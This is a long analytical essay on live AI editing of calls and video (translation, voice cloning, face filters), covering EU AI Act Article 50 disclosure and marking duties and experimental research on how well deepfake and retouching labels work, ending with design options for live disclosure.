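A translation that softens the wording can also be faithful. In a Spanish bar, "Ponme un café" is literally an order, "Put me a coffee", but nobody would find it rude. "Could I have a coffee?" is a better English translation because it keeps the customer's level of politeness. Rosa's "thief" is different because it is just as insulting in Spanish.

Medical interpreters have a good reply to the argument for silent repair. When an interpreter suspects that someone speaking a second language has said the wrong thing, their draft code suggests translating it back so that the speaker can confirm or correct it, and letting people resolve misunderstandings themselves. This takes longer, but the interpreter doesn't have to guess. Guessing is particularly dangerous in court, where a witness's slip may be the most important part of the evidence.

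The two views come partly from different jobs. A conference audience usually wants a clear account of a minister's policy, and interrupting to check one word would be awkward. A doctor may need to know that a patient has mixed up two medicines, because the confusion itself is a symptom or a risk.

Correcting a speaker's slip also requires good judgement about what the speaker meant, which a system lacks if it mistakes the "march" of progress for the month. For now, software should translate an apparent slip as the speaker said it and mark it as doubtful. Engineers could reasonably relax this rule for conference speeches once tests show that a system's corrections are nearly always right.

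### Translation in the speaker's own voice

Human interpreters usually speak in the first person, so a patient's "my chest hurts" stays "my chest hurts" rather than becoming "she says her chest hurts". This helps doctor and patient talk to each other directly. The doctor can hear two different voices, so he or she doesn't mistake the interpreter for the patient.

Software that copies the speaker's voice keeps the first person but removes this clue. The listener hears Rosa's voice saying that she isn't happy about the deposit. A voice filter without translation leaves her words alone, but this software chooses all of them, and the familiar voice makes them sound like her own choice. If the landlord later repeats these words to a mediator, he will sincerely say that he heard her say them.

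Sperber and colleagues suggest that copying a speaker's voice could show listeners which person the software is translating in a group conversation. Grandparents may also prefer their grandchild's voice to a stock voice. Neither benefit requires listeners to forget that a machine is involved, so the maker loses little by reminding them.

Current products give listeners quite different clues:

- The five systems in Ding's study, among them Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, show a transcript of the original next to the translation. Someone who reads a little English could spot "leaks" and wonder about it.
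- In Google Meet, listeners can tell from the faint original speech under the copied voice that they are hearing a translation, though not whether it is right.
- Google's glasses start translating after a two-finger tap on the frame, so the wearer knows. The person they are listening to may have no idea. Schenck notes that the glasses have no loudspeaker to translate the wearer's reply, so the other person doesn't hear the machine at all.

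The transcript is the most useful of these because it also helps the speaker. Rosa can't check the English, but if a screen showed her the Spanish the software had recognised, she could catch the first kind of mistake. She still wouldn't catch the softened insult, because the software recognised "ladrón" correctly and changed it afterwards. To catch that, she would need a second program to translate the English back into Spanish.

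European law has its own labelling rules for synthetic speech. Whatever the law requires, a short spoken notice at the start, in a voice that isn't Rosa's, would serve the same purpose as an interpreter's introduction. It should tell both people that software is choosing the words and may get some wrong.

### When the system may be wrong

Interpreters have several ways of dealing with doubt, and software could copy most of them. One is to leave out whatever they are unsure of. In Sunak's speech, one system recognised "raw computing power" as "rule computing power", and another as "real computing power", and both translated the wrong word. Ding points out that a human who was unsure about "raw" would probably say only "computing power", which loses a little detail but tells the listener nothing false.

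When a doubtful word is too important to leave out, the software can flag it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of an interpreter who tells the audience that the speaker "may have said 'revenue'". The software could also ask the speaker to repeat the word. If it finds an earlier mistake, it should announce the correction instead of quietly using the right word from then on. The draft medical code suggests starting with "The interpreter made a mistake", and a machine could use a similar sentence in a voice that is clearly its own.

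Constant interruptions would make conversation impossible, so the maker has to decide how much doubt is worth mentioning. Let *p* be the probability that a translation is wrong, *L* the harm if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of interrupting. If an interruption would catch the mistake, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If mistranslating a dose of medicine is a thousand times worse than a short pause, the software should pause to check any dose with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If mistranslating a dish in a restaurant is only five times worse than a pause, the software should interrupt only when the chance of error is above 20 per cent. Using the same threshold for both conversations would either cause tiresome interruptions in the restaurant or let dangerous errors through in the clinic.

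Estimating *p* is the difficulty. Software may recognise the word "march" with near certainty and still choose the wrong meaning. In Ding's interview extract, faulty recognition caused only about 18 per cent of the best system's major errors, so a warning based on recognition alone would have missed most of them. Makers would have to test how often their systems' high-confidence output is wrong, and should use real conversations as well as prepared speeches.

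Numbers are worth checking even when the software's confidence is high, because they are easy to confuse and mistakes are often serious. They are also easy to check, since most people can read digits whatever language they speak. If the software displayed "50" to both people on a call, a customer who had said "fifteen" could correct it at once.

Some conversations need a human interpreter. SAFE AI Task Force (2025), an American group, has released a toolkit to help organisations decide which ones, and NCIHC (2024) tells hospitals to ask how they would bring an interpreter in halfway through a session. Patients can't be the only ones responsible for requesting an interpreter, because a wrong translation may sound as fluent as a right one. Software that detects repeated confusion could also call one. If the patient is about to consent to an operation, the interpreter should be there from the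 start.

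## What European law requires to be disclosed

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required disclosure of some live edits. Providers, who make AI systems, must put a hidden mark in the images, sound and text their systems produce, so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell people, in a way they can see or hear, when they are showing them a deep fake.

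Most of the detail about particular edits comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably follow them until it does.

### Who has to comply, and since when

The law's one grace period gave providers whose generative systems were on the EU market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Businesses that use those systems got no extra time. For example, a company that gave its presenter a different face during a live product launch in September had to tell viewers, even if the software's maker did not yet have to mark the output.

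Article 50 applies to companies outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to see or hear the results. A call centre in Manila that phones customers in France therefore has much the same obligations as one in Lyon. Fines for breaking the rules can be up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, though after a live call they may have no recording as evidence.

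The duty to disclose deep fakes applies only to professional users. The Commission counts an activity as professional if someone regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a job or business. A man who slims his face on a video date has no duty to disclose it under Article 50, but he might if he did the same every week on a livestream selling skin cream. The final guidelines exempt deep fakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, had relied on the draft guidelines and wrote that the duty might extend to deep fakes that individuals post about matters of public interest.

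When employees edit their calls on their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer. It is less clear who the deployer is when an employee turns on a filter on her own initiative before meeting a client. Her use isn't purely personal, but the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system, and her employer may not know she is using it. An employer could avoid the problem by telling staff which filters they may use.

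Two other parts of Article 50 mostly don't apply to live edits. One requires makers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Commission doesn't apply it to translation tools, or to software that helps customer service agents communicate, because the caller is still talking to a person. The other requires businesses to tell people when software is inferring their emotions from their face or voice. This could cover a call-centre program that detects anger in a customer's voice and softens it for the agent. The business would have to tell the customer about the detection, but not necessarily about the softening.

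### When the maker must mark an edit

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers add two hidden marks to most pictures and sound, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. One is signed metadata, a tamper-evident record that accompanies the content. The other is a watermark, a pattern that software can find but people don't notice. Providers also have to offer a way to detect their marks.

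Hidden marks help someone in the middle of a call only if that person suspects something and runs a detector. The law requires people to get information by their "first exposure" to content, but for hidden marks the Commission takes this to mean the moment someone decides to check.

Providers don't have to mark two kinds of edit:

- **Standard editing** prepares existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new, for example by fixing technical errors. An edit goes beyond this if it changes the content in a material way that affects its meaning, style or intent.
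- **Edits without substantial alteration** leave what the user put in, and what it means, largely as they were. The Commission wants providers to judge this case by case, considering the format, the type of media and, again, any effect on meaning, style or intent.

The exception for edits without substantial alteration probably matters more for live edits, since people on a call aren't usually preparing anything for publication. In practice the two exceptions overlap so much that the Commission gives a single list of examples for both. If a program can make both minor and major changes, its maker has to mark only the output with major changes. The maker of a video-call program that offers noise reduction and face replacement would have to mark the replaced faces but not the cleaned-up sound.

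The word "style" could cause difficulty for accent software, which is designed to preserve what people say but change how they say it. The Commission says a radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less noise isn't a deep fake, provided the edit doesn't alter the speakers' words or "their way of speaking". That example concerns a different duty, but it suggests that makers should mark converted accents.

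### What counts as a deep fake

An AI-made or AI-altered image, video or sound is a deep fake if it meets four conditions:

1. It closely resembles its subject.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could exist or have existed.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event, or other living thing such as an animal.
4. It would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

The second condition covers even realistic faces that belong to nobody, because such people could exist. A company that gives its sales staff such faces therefore has to label them, but it wouldn't have to label plainly unreal ones, such as dragons' heads.

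In the fourth condition, "authentic" concerns whether content is what it purports to be, including whether a person really looked or behaved as shown, while "truthful" concerns whether what the content represents is correct. A good translation in a copy of the speaker's voice can be truthful without being authentic, because it conveys what the speaker meant in words they never spoke.

Under European law, content can be a deep fake even if nobody intends to deceive. If a company replaces an agent's face to protect her from a stalker, the result can still be a deep fake. The legal test is therefore much closer to Carson's notion of misleading, which doesn't require intent, than to the traditional definition of deceiving. This makes a regulator's job much easier, because the regulator doesn't have to prove what a company wanted customers to believe.

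An edit doesn't meet the fourth condition if the people likely to see it don't expect it to be authentic, as with special effects in a film. The same should be true when a recruiter has agreed to interview candidates through software that disguises their gender. But the Commission requires deployers to consider everyone they can foresee in the audience, including children and people who know little about AI, rather than only an average viewer. A filter that misleads only the grandparents on a call could therefore meet the condition.

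Some edits are too minor to make something a deep fake. The Commission suggests that these could include lighting adjustments, noise removal, changes to background details and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". Whether an edit is minor enough depends on how it affects people's view of what is authentic or true in each case.

### Six edits put to the tests

The table shows how both duties apply to edits a business might use on a live call. Some answers are uncertain because the Commission's examples don't settle them.

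| Edit | Must the maker mark it? | Must the business disclose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise removal | No, if the meaning stays the same | No |
| Background blur | No | No |
| Skin smoothing | Probably not, if it is slight | Usually not, but it depends on the call |
| Body reshaping | Yes | Only if it would mislead about something significant |
| Realistic face replacement | Yes | Yes, if anyone likely to see it might believe it |
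| Translation in a cloned voice | Yes, because of the voice | Probably |

**Noise removal** is the easiest case, as long as the system removes only noise. The hiker's headset from the first section removes other people's speech, which is closer to removing people from a video. But the hiker uses it privately and so has no duty to disclose anything.

The Commission's list of exempt edits includes blurring a background, blurring faces and deleting a background altogether. A blurred background also can't easily be mistaken for a real place. Replacing the background is harder to classify. The Commission thinks a new background in an advertisement usually has little effect on what people believe about the product. But a consultant who works alone from a spare bedroom and shows clients a busy office with staff misleads them about something more important, and should disclose the replacement.

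Skin smoothing isn't named on any of the Commission's lists. "Non-substantive" cosmetic edits need no mark, but "substantial facial modification" does, and the guidelines don't specify how much smoothing counts as substantial. The answer also depends on the call. In a video appointment, smoothing could hide a rash, so a clinic could turn it off.

Body reshaping needs a mark because the Commission names changes to body shape and skin colour as substantial, but the result isn't necessarily a deep fake. A manager who edits an inch off her waist in a staff meeting could argue that this is a cosmetic adjustment nobody relies on. A fitness coach who does the same while selling a diet plan couldn't make that argument, because customers would take the coach's body as evidence that the plan works.

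**Face replacement** is the clearest candidate for both duties. The EU's guidance on its labels, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), lists an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in as an example of content to label as modified. An obvious cartoon face wouldn't need the label, because no viewer would believe the caller looked like that.

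**Translation in a cloned voice** usually happens in stages, which the guidelines treat differently. The Commission exempts transcription and the translation of text from marking, so translated captions probably need no mark. But it requires a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The software could show the landlord a translation of Rosa's complaint in an unmarked caption, but it would have to mark the same words if it spoke them in a copy of her voice.

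The law firm Reed Smith says the exemption for translated text is new in the final guidelines. Some summaries still differ from the final text. Orrick's August summary, for example, lists translations and blurred faces among the edits that aren't exempt.

People with disabilities who speak through a custom artificial voice have a separate exemption. The Commission reasons that this assistive technology conveys what the person wanted to say without altering its meaning. That reasoning would also cover an accurate translation in a cloned voice, but the Commission hasn't extended the exemption to translation. The distinction makes sense, because the user of an assistive voice normally chooses the words.

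A cloned voice closely resembles a real person's, so whether it counts as a deep fake depends only on whether listeners would take it to be authentic. They might not if they can hear the original speech underneath, but a business would be unwise to rely on this when the notice takes a few seconds. Article 50 only requires the business to say that the voice is artificial. It doesn't require the translation to be accurate, so a landlord who had heard a lawful notice could still think that Rosa was only mildly annoyed.

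### Glasses and unrecorded scenes

The Commission treats augmented reality as video, because it consists of a sequence of images over time. Glasses that use AI to change how a street looks therefore fall under the same marking rule as a program that changes a film. The rule doesn't cover very short outputs, such as single words and interface labels. A caption floating beside a hospital would probably be exempt, but changing the hospital's own sign to read "hotel" probably wouldn't be, because that would alter the image of a real object.

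Makers of glasses may have another way out. The Commission says a provider *may* be exempt from marking content generated in real time if all of the following are true:

- people see or hear it immediately;
- nobody records it, stores it or passes it on;
- marking it isn't technically feasible;
- the people exposed to it know that AI made or changed it.

The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, where the person exposed is normally the user. It is less clear whether a video call qualifies. The software sends the edited picture to somebody else, which could be part of showing it for the first time rather than passing it on.

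If calls do qualify, the exemption could help the person at the other end more than the rule does. For example, a dating app might have a filter that reshapes bodies. If its maker watermarks the live video, it has met its duty, and the other dater may never learn about the filter. If a watermark isn't feasible, the maker can skip it only by making the other dater aware of the edit, perhaps with a notice on the screen. As live watermarking improves, fewer makers will be able to use the exemption, and fewer people will get that notice.

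The exemption covers only hidden marks, so a business that shows a deep fake live still has to disclose it, whether or not anyone is recording.

### Telling people during a live call

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the two duties into practical steps. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

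As Orrick describes it, the code requires video to carry a visible label at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals, either in the picture itself or in an equivalent overlay. For sound alone, deployers must give a short spoken notice in plain language at the beginning. In live or long recordings, they must repeat it after interruptions and at intervals, and add a visible label if listeners have a screen.

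The repetition is for people who join late or see only a clip, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). An earlier, stricter draft called for both an opening disclaimer and a persistent indicator on live video, according to the law firm Ashurst.

Labels shown at intervals will miss some of the viewers they are meant for. If a broadcaster shows a label every ten minutes, someone who starts watching at a random moment waits five minutes for it on average. A person who watches for three minutes has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing it. A persistent label would reach everybody, but it would cover part of the picture.

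The Commission says that first exposure applies separately to every person. Video-call programs can detect when each participant joins, so they could show the notice to each one at that point. This would be more useful to someone who joins late than a label shown only at the start.

The disclosure must also be easy to notice and understand. A sentence in the terms of use or deep in a menu isn't enough. On a translated call, a disclosure spoken only in English would be no use to Rosa, so the software should give it in both languages.

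Deployers can use a free EU icon showing the letters "AI", on its own or with the word "generated" or "modified". They can also write their own text, as in Certifico's example of a video with the words "voices generated with" followed by the icon. Viewers can tell from such a caption which part to doubt, but the law doesn't require that much detail. DLA Piper stresses that the label shows where content came from and doesn't guarantee its quality.

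### Edits a newsroom would forbid

The Commission gives removing a passer-by from the background as an example of an edit that might be too minor to create a deep fake. The Associated Press dropped Narciso Contreras over a similar edit. Newsrooms would also object to several edits that the Commission exempts from marking, including obscuring a background, colouring a black-and-white picture and using AI to complete a picture's edges.

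They differ because newsrooms judge an edit by what it changed, while the Commission judges it by its effect on the people who see it. Article 50 therefore leaves the company making or using an edit to decide whether it is harmless, and the company has an interest in deciding that it is. Garina criticises the code for leaving the line between deep fakes and ordinary editing to case-by-case judgement, and expects uncertainty to continue until authorities start enforcing the rules.

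The looser test still makes sense for most calls. Strict newsroom rules would require callers to label a blurred background, and people would soon ignore the labels. The Commission is also stricter about journalism. It warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a news picture, beyond normal editorial practice, may change what people believe is authentic. Removing a passer-by from a shoe advertisement might therefore need no label, but removing one from live coverage of a protest probably would.

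The Commission's list of changes that need a mark specifically includes altering a person's skin colour, so it is clearer on this point than the newsroom limits on toning. An AI-made version of Time's O. J. Simpson cover would need a mark no matter how much of the photo's detail it kept.

Article 50 covers only AI. CBS added a realistic billboard to a live news report from Times Square without using AI. A European broadcaster that did the same with AI would probably have to label it. If the broadcaster used a conventional graphics program instead, Article 50 wouldn't apply, even though viewers would be just as wrong about what was in the square.

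### People who get no notice

The largest gap is in private calls. If someone uses a body-slimming filter on a video date, the filter's maker may have to mark the picture, but the user doesn't have to mention the filter. It's unclear whether a job candidate has to disclose gaze correction, because applying for work isn't purely personal but may not count as professional either.

Article 50 protects people exposed to edited content, so it also leaves out sources, the people whose speech or appearance is edited. Only the agent, who hears the edited voice, might be entitled to a notice about the call-centre software. The customer whose "fifteen" became "fifty" would not be notified, and so would have no reason to repeat the number. A stranger made to look ridiculous by someone's glasses would not be notified either, and the wearer, as a private user, has no duty to disclose the edit to anyone.

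Other laws partly fill this gap. A business that makes a deep fake of an identifiable living person must follow EU data protection law, which requires it to tell people how it uses their data. DLA Piper notes that French criminal law prohibits spreading AI-altered images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless the alteration is obvious or disclosed. This law would help the victim of a fake video, but probably not someone whose image or words are altered only for the person wearing the device.

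China gives the people whose faces or voices are edited more protection than the EU does. Under its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt users to tell the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also require hidden marks and visible or audible labels on content such as face swaps and imitated voices. China makes the service responsible for more of the labelling than the EU does, so labelling depends less on whether the user is a professional.

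California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, gives users more choice. Makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, and must give users the option to add a visible one. Someone who wants to hide a filter from a date can leave the visible disclosure off.

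## What disclosure can and cannot do

Someone using a face-slimming filter on a video date could decide to mention it, whatever the law requires. The other person would then know that the picture isn't quite accurate, but not how the face looks without the filter. People use the word "disclosure" for all of the following, though they help to very different degrees:

- **A notice** that an edit is on, such as a small "filter" sign in the corner of the screen.
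- **A description** of what the edit changes, such as "narrows the face and smooths the skin".
- **Access to the original**, such as a button that shows the unfiltered face.
- **A record** for later checking, such as a saved copy of the unedited video or a log of the filter's settings.

A notice gives the other person a reason to be cautious, and a description gives them some idea of what to be cautious about. Access to the original lets them compare the two versions. A record doesn't help during the date, but it could settle an argument afterwards. European law mostly requires notices, along with hidden marks that software can check.

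### The argument that disclosure is enough

1. The perceiver knows about the edit before relying on anything it affects.
2. People who know about an edit discount what it affects.
3. Someone who knows about the edit and stays on the call has accepted it.

Therefore whoever makes the edit owes the perceiver nothing more.

Relying on disclosure assumes that adults can look after themselves, and it lets people keep their filters without a regulator deciding which ones are good. The third premise fails when leaving is difficult, as it often is for employees. The second is a psychological claim that researchers have tested, though almost always with recorded videos, photographs or written text.

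A viewer who completely discounts an edit believes what they would have believed without seeing the edited part. This should be possible in principle with gaze correction, because a viewer who knows about the software can ignore the caller's eyes and judge the caller by their answers.

### Do warned viewers discount a fake?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. For the deepfake version, the researchers swapped the actor's face for someone else's. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words.

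Participants then rated whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). These are the averages from the second experiment:

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control | −0.29 | – | – |

If warned viewers had discounted the deepfake completely, their rating would have matched the control group's. The share of the video's influence that survived the specific warning was

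(0.62 + 0.29) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.91 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 0.37.

The warning removed a little under two thirds of the effect. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

Disbelief in the warning only partly explains why warned participants relied on the deepfakes. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still relied on the confession.

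The fictional story may have inflated these results. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as film audiences consider a character guilty of murder even though they know an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. In the video, a fake podcast guest accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning again reduced the video's effect without removing it. Some participants also heard a voice-over describing the guest as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. When participants got both the warning and this voice-over, the video still had about half the effect it had on viewers who heard no warning and thought the guest was a respected doctor.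 This case was fictional too, so the same doubt applies.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants fall back on the original account after a warning because they have no other. If the politician wasn't driving, participants don't know who was. The call-centre agent who hears "fifty" is in a similar position. A notice that the software sometimes changes numbers may make the agent uneasy, but "fifty" is still the only number the agent has to write down. Asking the customer to repeat the amount would give the agent something to replace it with.

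Being influenced by something artificial isn't always a mistake, and disclosure may not prevent it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI model had written the messages, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants believed the labels and that the messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average.

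What people pick up from a live face or voice is much more like a confession than an argument. A confession is evidence only if the person really made it, whereas a good argument for paying student athletes is just as good whoever wrote it.

Other results are more favourable to labels. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed labelled videos of Joe Biden, then the US president, to 204 people. Participants later correctly identified 93.8 per cent of the fake videos and 84.2 per cent of the real ones. So people can remember which video was fake, at least for a while, and still find it hard to disregard.

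None of these participants could talk to the person on the screen. Someone on a live call can ask a follow-up question, but also has to keep the conversation going while allowing for the edit. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

### Labels on retouched bodies

Knowing about an edit may do even less to change how it makes people feel. France, Israel and Norway require labels on some retouched commercial images, in the hope that people will stop comparing themselves with the edited bodies. *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, which covered 15 experiments published by February 2019, found that such labels didn't reduce women's dissatisfaction with their bodies.

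Some labels made things worse. One of the researchers, McComb, told York University that labels naming the altered body part or warning about harm seemed to trigger negative feelings in women who were already very unhappy with their bodies. *Reality check* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2013), an eye-tracking experiment with 60 women, may help explain this. When a label on a fashion advertisement named a body part, some of the women looked from the label straight to that part.

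In *Illegally beautiful?*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 480 American adults an Instagram post in which an influencer promoted an invented skincare brand, to compare notices of retouching with descriptions of it. The post had no disclosure, a general statement that the photo was retouched, a statement of which part was retouched, or a description of exactly how it was retouched.

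The general statement didn't significantly affect trust. Naming the retouched part lowered trust in both the influencer and the brand, and the full account lowered trust in the brand. No disclosure directly changed how much viewers compared their bodies with the influencer's. The detailed ones had a small indirect effect, because people who trusted the post less also compared themselves less.

In one of the few results on live edits, *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) reports that users of augmented-reality slimming filters had a more distorted view of their own bodies and a stronger wish to lose weight, because they compared themselves with the filtered version. People who put a slimming filter on themselves presumably know what it does, so a notice would add little.

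Seeing the original might help more. In *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026), 265 women, mostly around 20, looked at idealised pictures or videos, with or without the unedited versions beside them. Those who saw both versions felt better about their bodies afterwards. But those who saw only the idealised version felt slightly better too, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from seeing the unedited version.

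### Trust in what has no label

A label can also change how people see the content around it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI posts carried a label. Participants judged whether the event in each post had really happened, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

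A label lowered the trust rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09. Participants who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images about 0.02 higher. Much of that increase was for genuine photographs, where more trust was warranted. For unlabelled AI images, the increase was only 0.011, which could have been due to chance.

Even a small rise could matter if few edits carry labels. Let *p* be the share of edited images with a label. If the rise is real and stays the same however many labels people see, labels reduce misplaced trust overall only when

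0.091 × *p* > 0.011 × (1 − *p*),

which means that at least 11 per cent of edited images must carry one. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that labelling a handful of edits could be worse than labelling none.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar rise in trust from two experiments with 11,044 people, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on credibility warnings found that the effect persisted even after participants learned how the labelling worked. The effect is probably real but small.

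On a video call with six people, a "face edited" label on one of them could make the other five look more trustworthy than they are. This is likely in Europe, where professional users must disclose deep fakes but private users don't have to. Video call software could instead mark each picture as edited, unedited or unknown, so that viewers wouldn't take a missing label as a guarantee that a picture is unedited.

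People also read too much into the label itself. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with pictures (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

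Many participants apparently took "made with AI" as a sign that the claim was false. A landlord who read a translation notice the same way might doubt an accurate sentence from his tenant, and she would lose credibility because the software disclosed its role.

### The cost of admitting it

People who admit to using AI can lose other people's trust even when they have done nothing wrong. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this consistently in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that neither different wording nor compulsory disclosure prevented the loss. The experiments were about using AI for work and study, so the loss of trust from disclosing a face filter could be larger or smaller.

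Being found out later costs more trust than admitting it, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*. But this encourages honesty only if people expect others to find out. Let *d* be the trust someone loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount they lose if others find out, and *q* the chance of that happening. A selfish person will keep quiet when

*q* × *e* < *d*.

If being found out is twice as damaging as disclosing an edit, hiding the edit does less damage on average whenever the chance of being found out is below half. On a live call, that chance is often close to zero. Nobody in the speed-dating experiment consciously noticed that software had changed their partner's smile.

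Voluntary disclosure therefore puts honest users at a disadvantage. A call program that displays the sign automatically would remove the temptation to hide the edit, but users would still lose some trust.

More detail doesn't always make this worse. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered detailed labels on AI images clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with the images just as much. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures of AI use in news lowered readers' trust. These results may differ from those of Pfeuffer and colleagues because details about a retouched body embarrass the person in the picture, while a note that software removed an echo embarrasses nobody.

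### Five designs for live use

| Design | Attention | Privacy | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant on-screen sign | A little, throughout the call | Everyone learns that this person uses an edit | None |
| Spoken notice | Full attention for a few seconds | The same | A few seconds each time |
| Button for the unedited view | None until somebody presses it | Can reveal what the source wanted to hide | Very little |
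| Signed provenance data | None until somebody checks, unless the program checks automatically | May identify the person, device or software | From almost none to about a second |
| Stored original | None during the call | Somebody keeps a recording | None |

A constant visual sign is the simplest design and the only one that reaches people who join late without interrupting anyone. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite interviews in which visually impaired people struggled to use visual signs of AI content. Visually impaired participants would need a spoken notice and deaf participants a visual one, so a call program should offer both.

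**A button for the unedited view** works best when the edit happens on the perceiver's own device, as with glasses that can hide every overlay at once. The device already has the original, and showing it takes almost no extra work. If the sender makes the edit, the sender's program would have to transmit both pictures, and the viewer could then see the face the sender had chosen not to show. The button therefore suits edits that the source never asked for. A customer loses no privacy if an agent switches off voice-altering software and hears the customer's real voice.

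As with the glasses, the button helps only if someone thinks to press it, and an agent who clearly hears "fifty" has no reason to do so.

**Signed provenance data** is metadata that records how a picture or recording was made and edited. The EU's code calls for signed metadata of this kind, and several social media platforms read the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's (C2PA) standard form of it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes the data, so a picture without it may be genuine.

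A call has no finished file to sign, so the sender's program would have to sign the stream in pieces. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long. Signing every 20 milliseconds of sound would add 50 signatures, or about 26 kilobits, each second, roughly as much data as the compressed speech itself. Signing once a second would add very little data, but the listener's program would then have to either hold the sound for up to a second to check it, or play it at once and warn the listener afterwards if the check failed.

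A valid signature would show only which software handled the sound. If a translation program turned "You are a thief" into a polite complaint, the signature on the result could still be valid.

**Storing the original** is the only design that could show weeks later that the customer said "fifteen". Storage is cheap, since eight hours of compressed speech takes up less than 100 megabytes. The main drawback is that somebody holds a recording of everything the customer said, and perhaps of an agent's natural accent or a caller's undisguised face.

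The software could limit this by saving only short clips that contain numbers, then deleting them once the customer has paid the bill. On a private call, a device could keep the last minute in memory and save it only if somebody asks. That would help with a mistake people notice straight away, but not with one they find on next month's bill.

### Will people stop noticing?

Critics often object that people learn to ignore constant notices. Bury and colleagues found that women did look at the labels on magazine advertisements, but the women had come to a laboratory to look at those pages. Spearing and colleagues showed participants the warning alone for at least five seconds, and they admit that real warnings are often subtler and may go unnoticed.

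Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Participants later had trouble remembering where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. These results don't show how people treat a disclosure notice on their hundredth call of the month, but they are unlikely to pay more attention to it by then.

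Ignoring a sign can also be sensible. If 90 out of 100 work calls involve only noise reduction or a blurred background, and 5 involve software that reshapes a face, a sign for every edit would appear on 95 calls and matter on about 5. A sign that appeared only for the reshaped faces would give people a much better reason to pay attention.

Careful wording on a label may not be enough to separate serious edits from trivial ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that people reacted mainly to the presence of a label. The program should therefore leave trivial edits unlabeled and show a new label when any other edit starts or changes.

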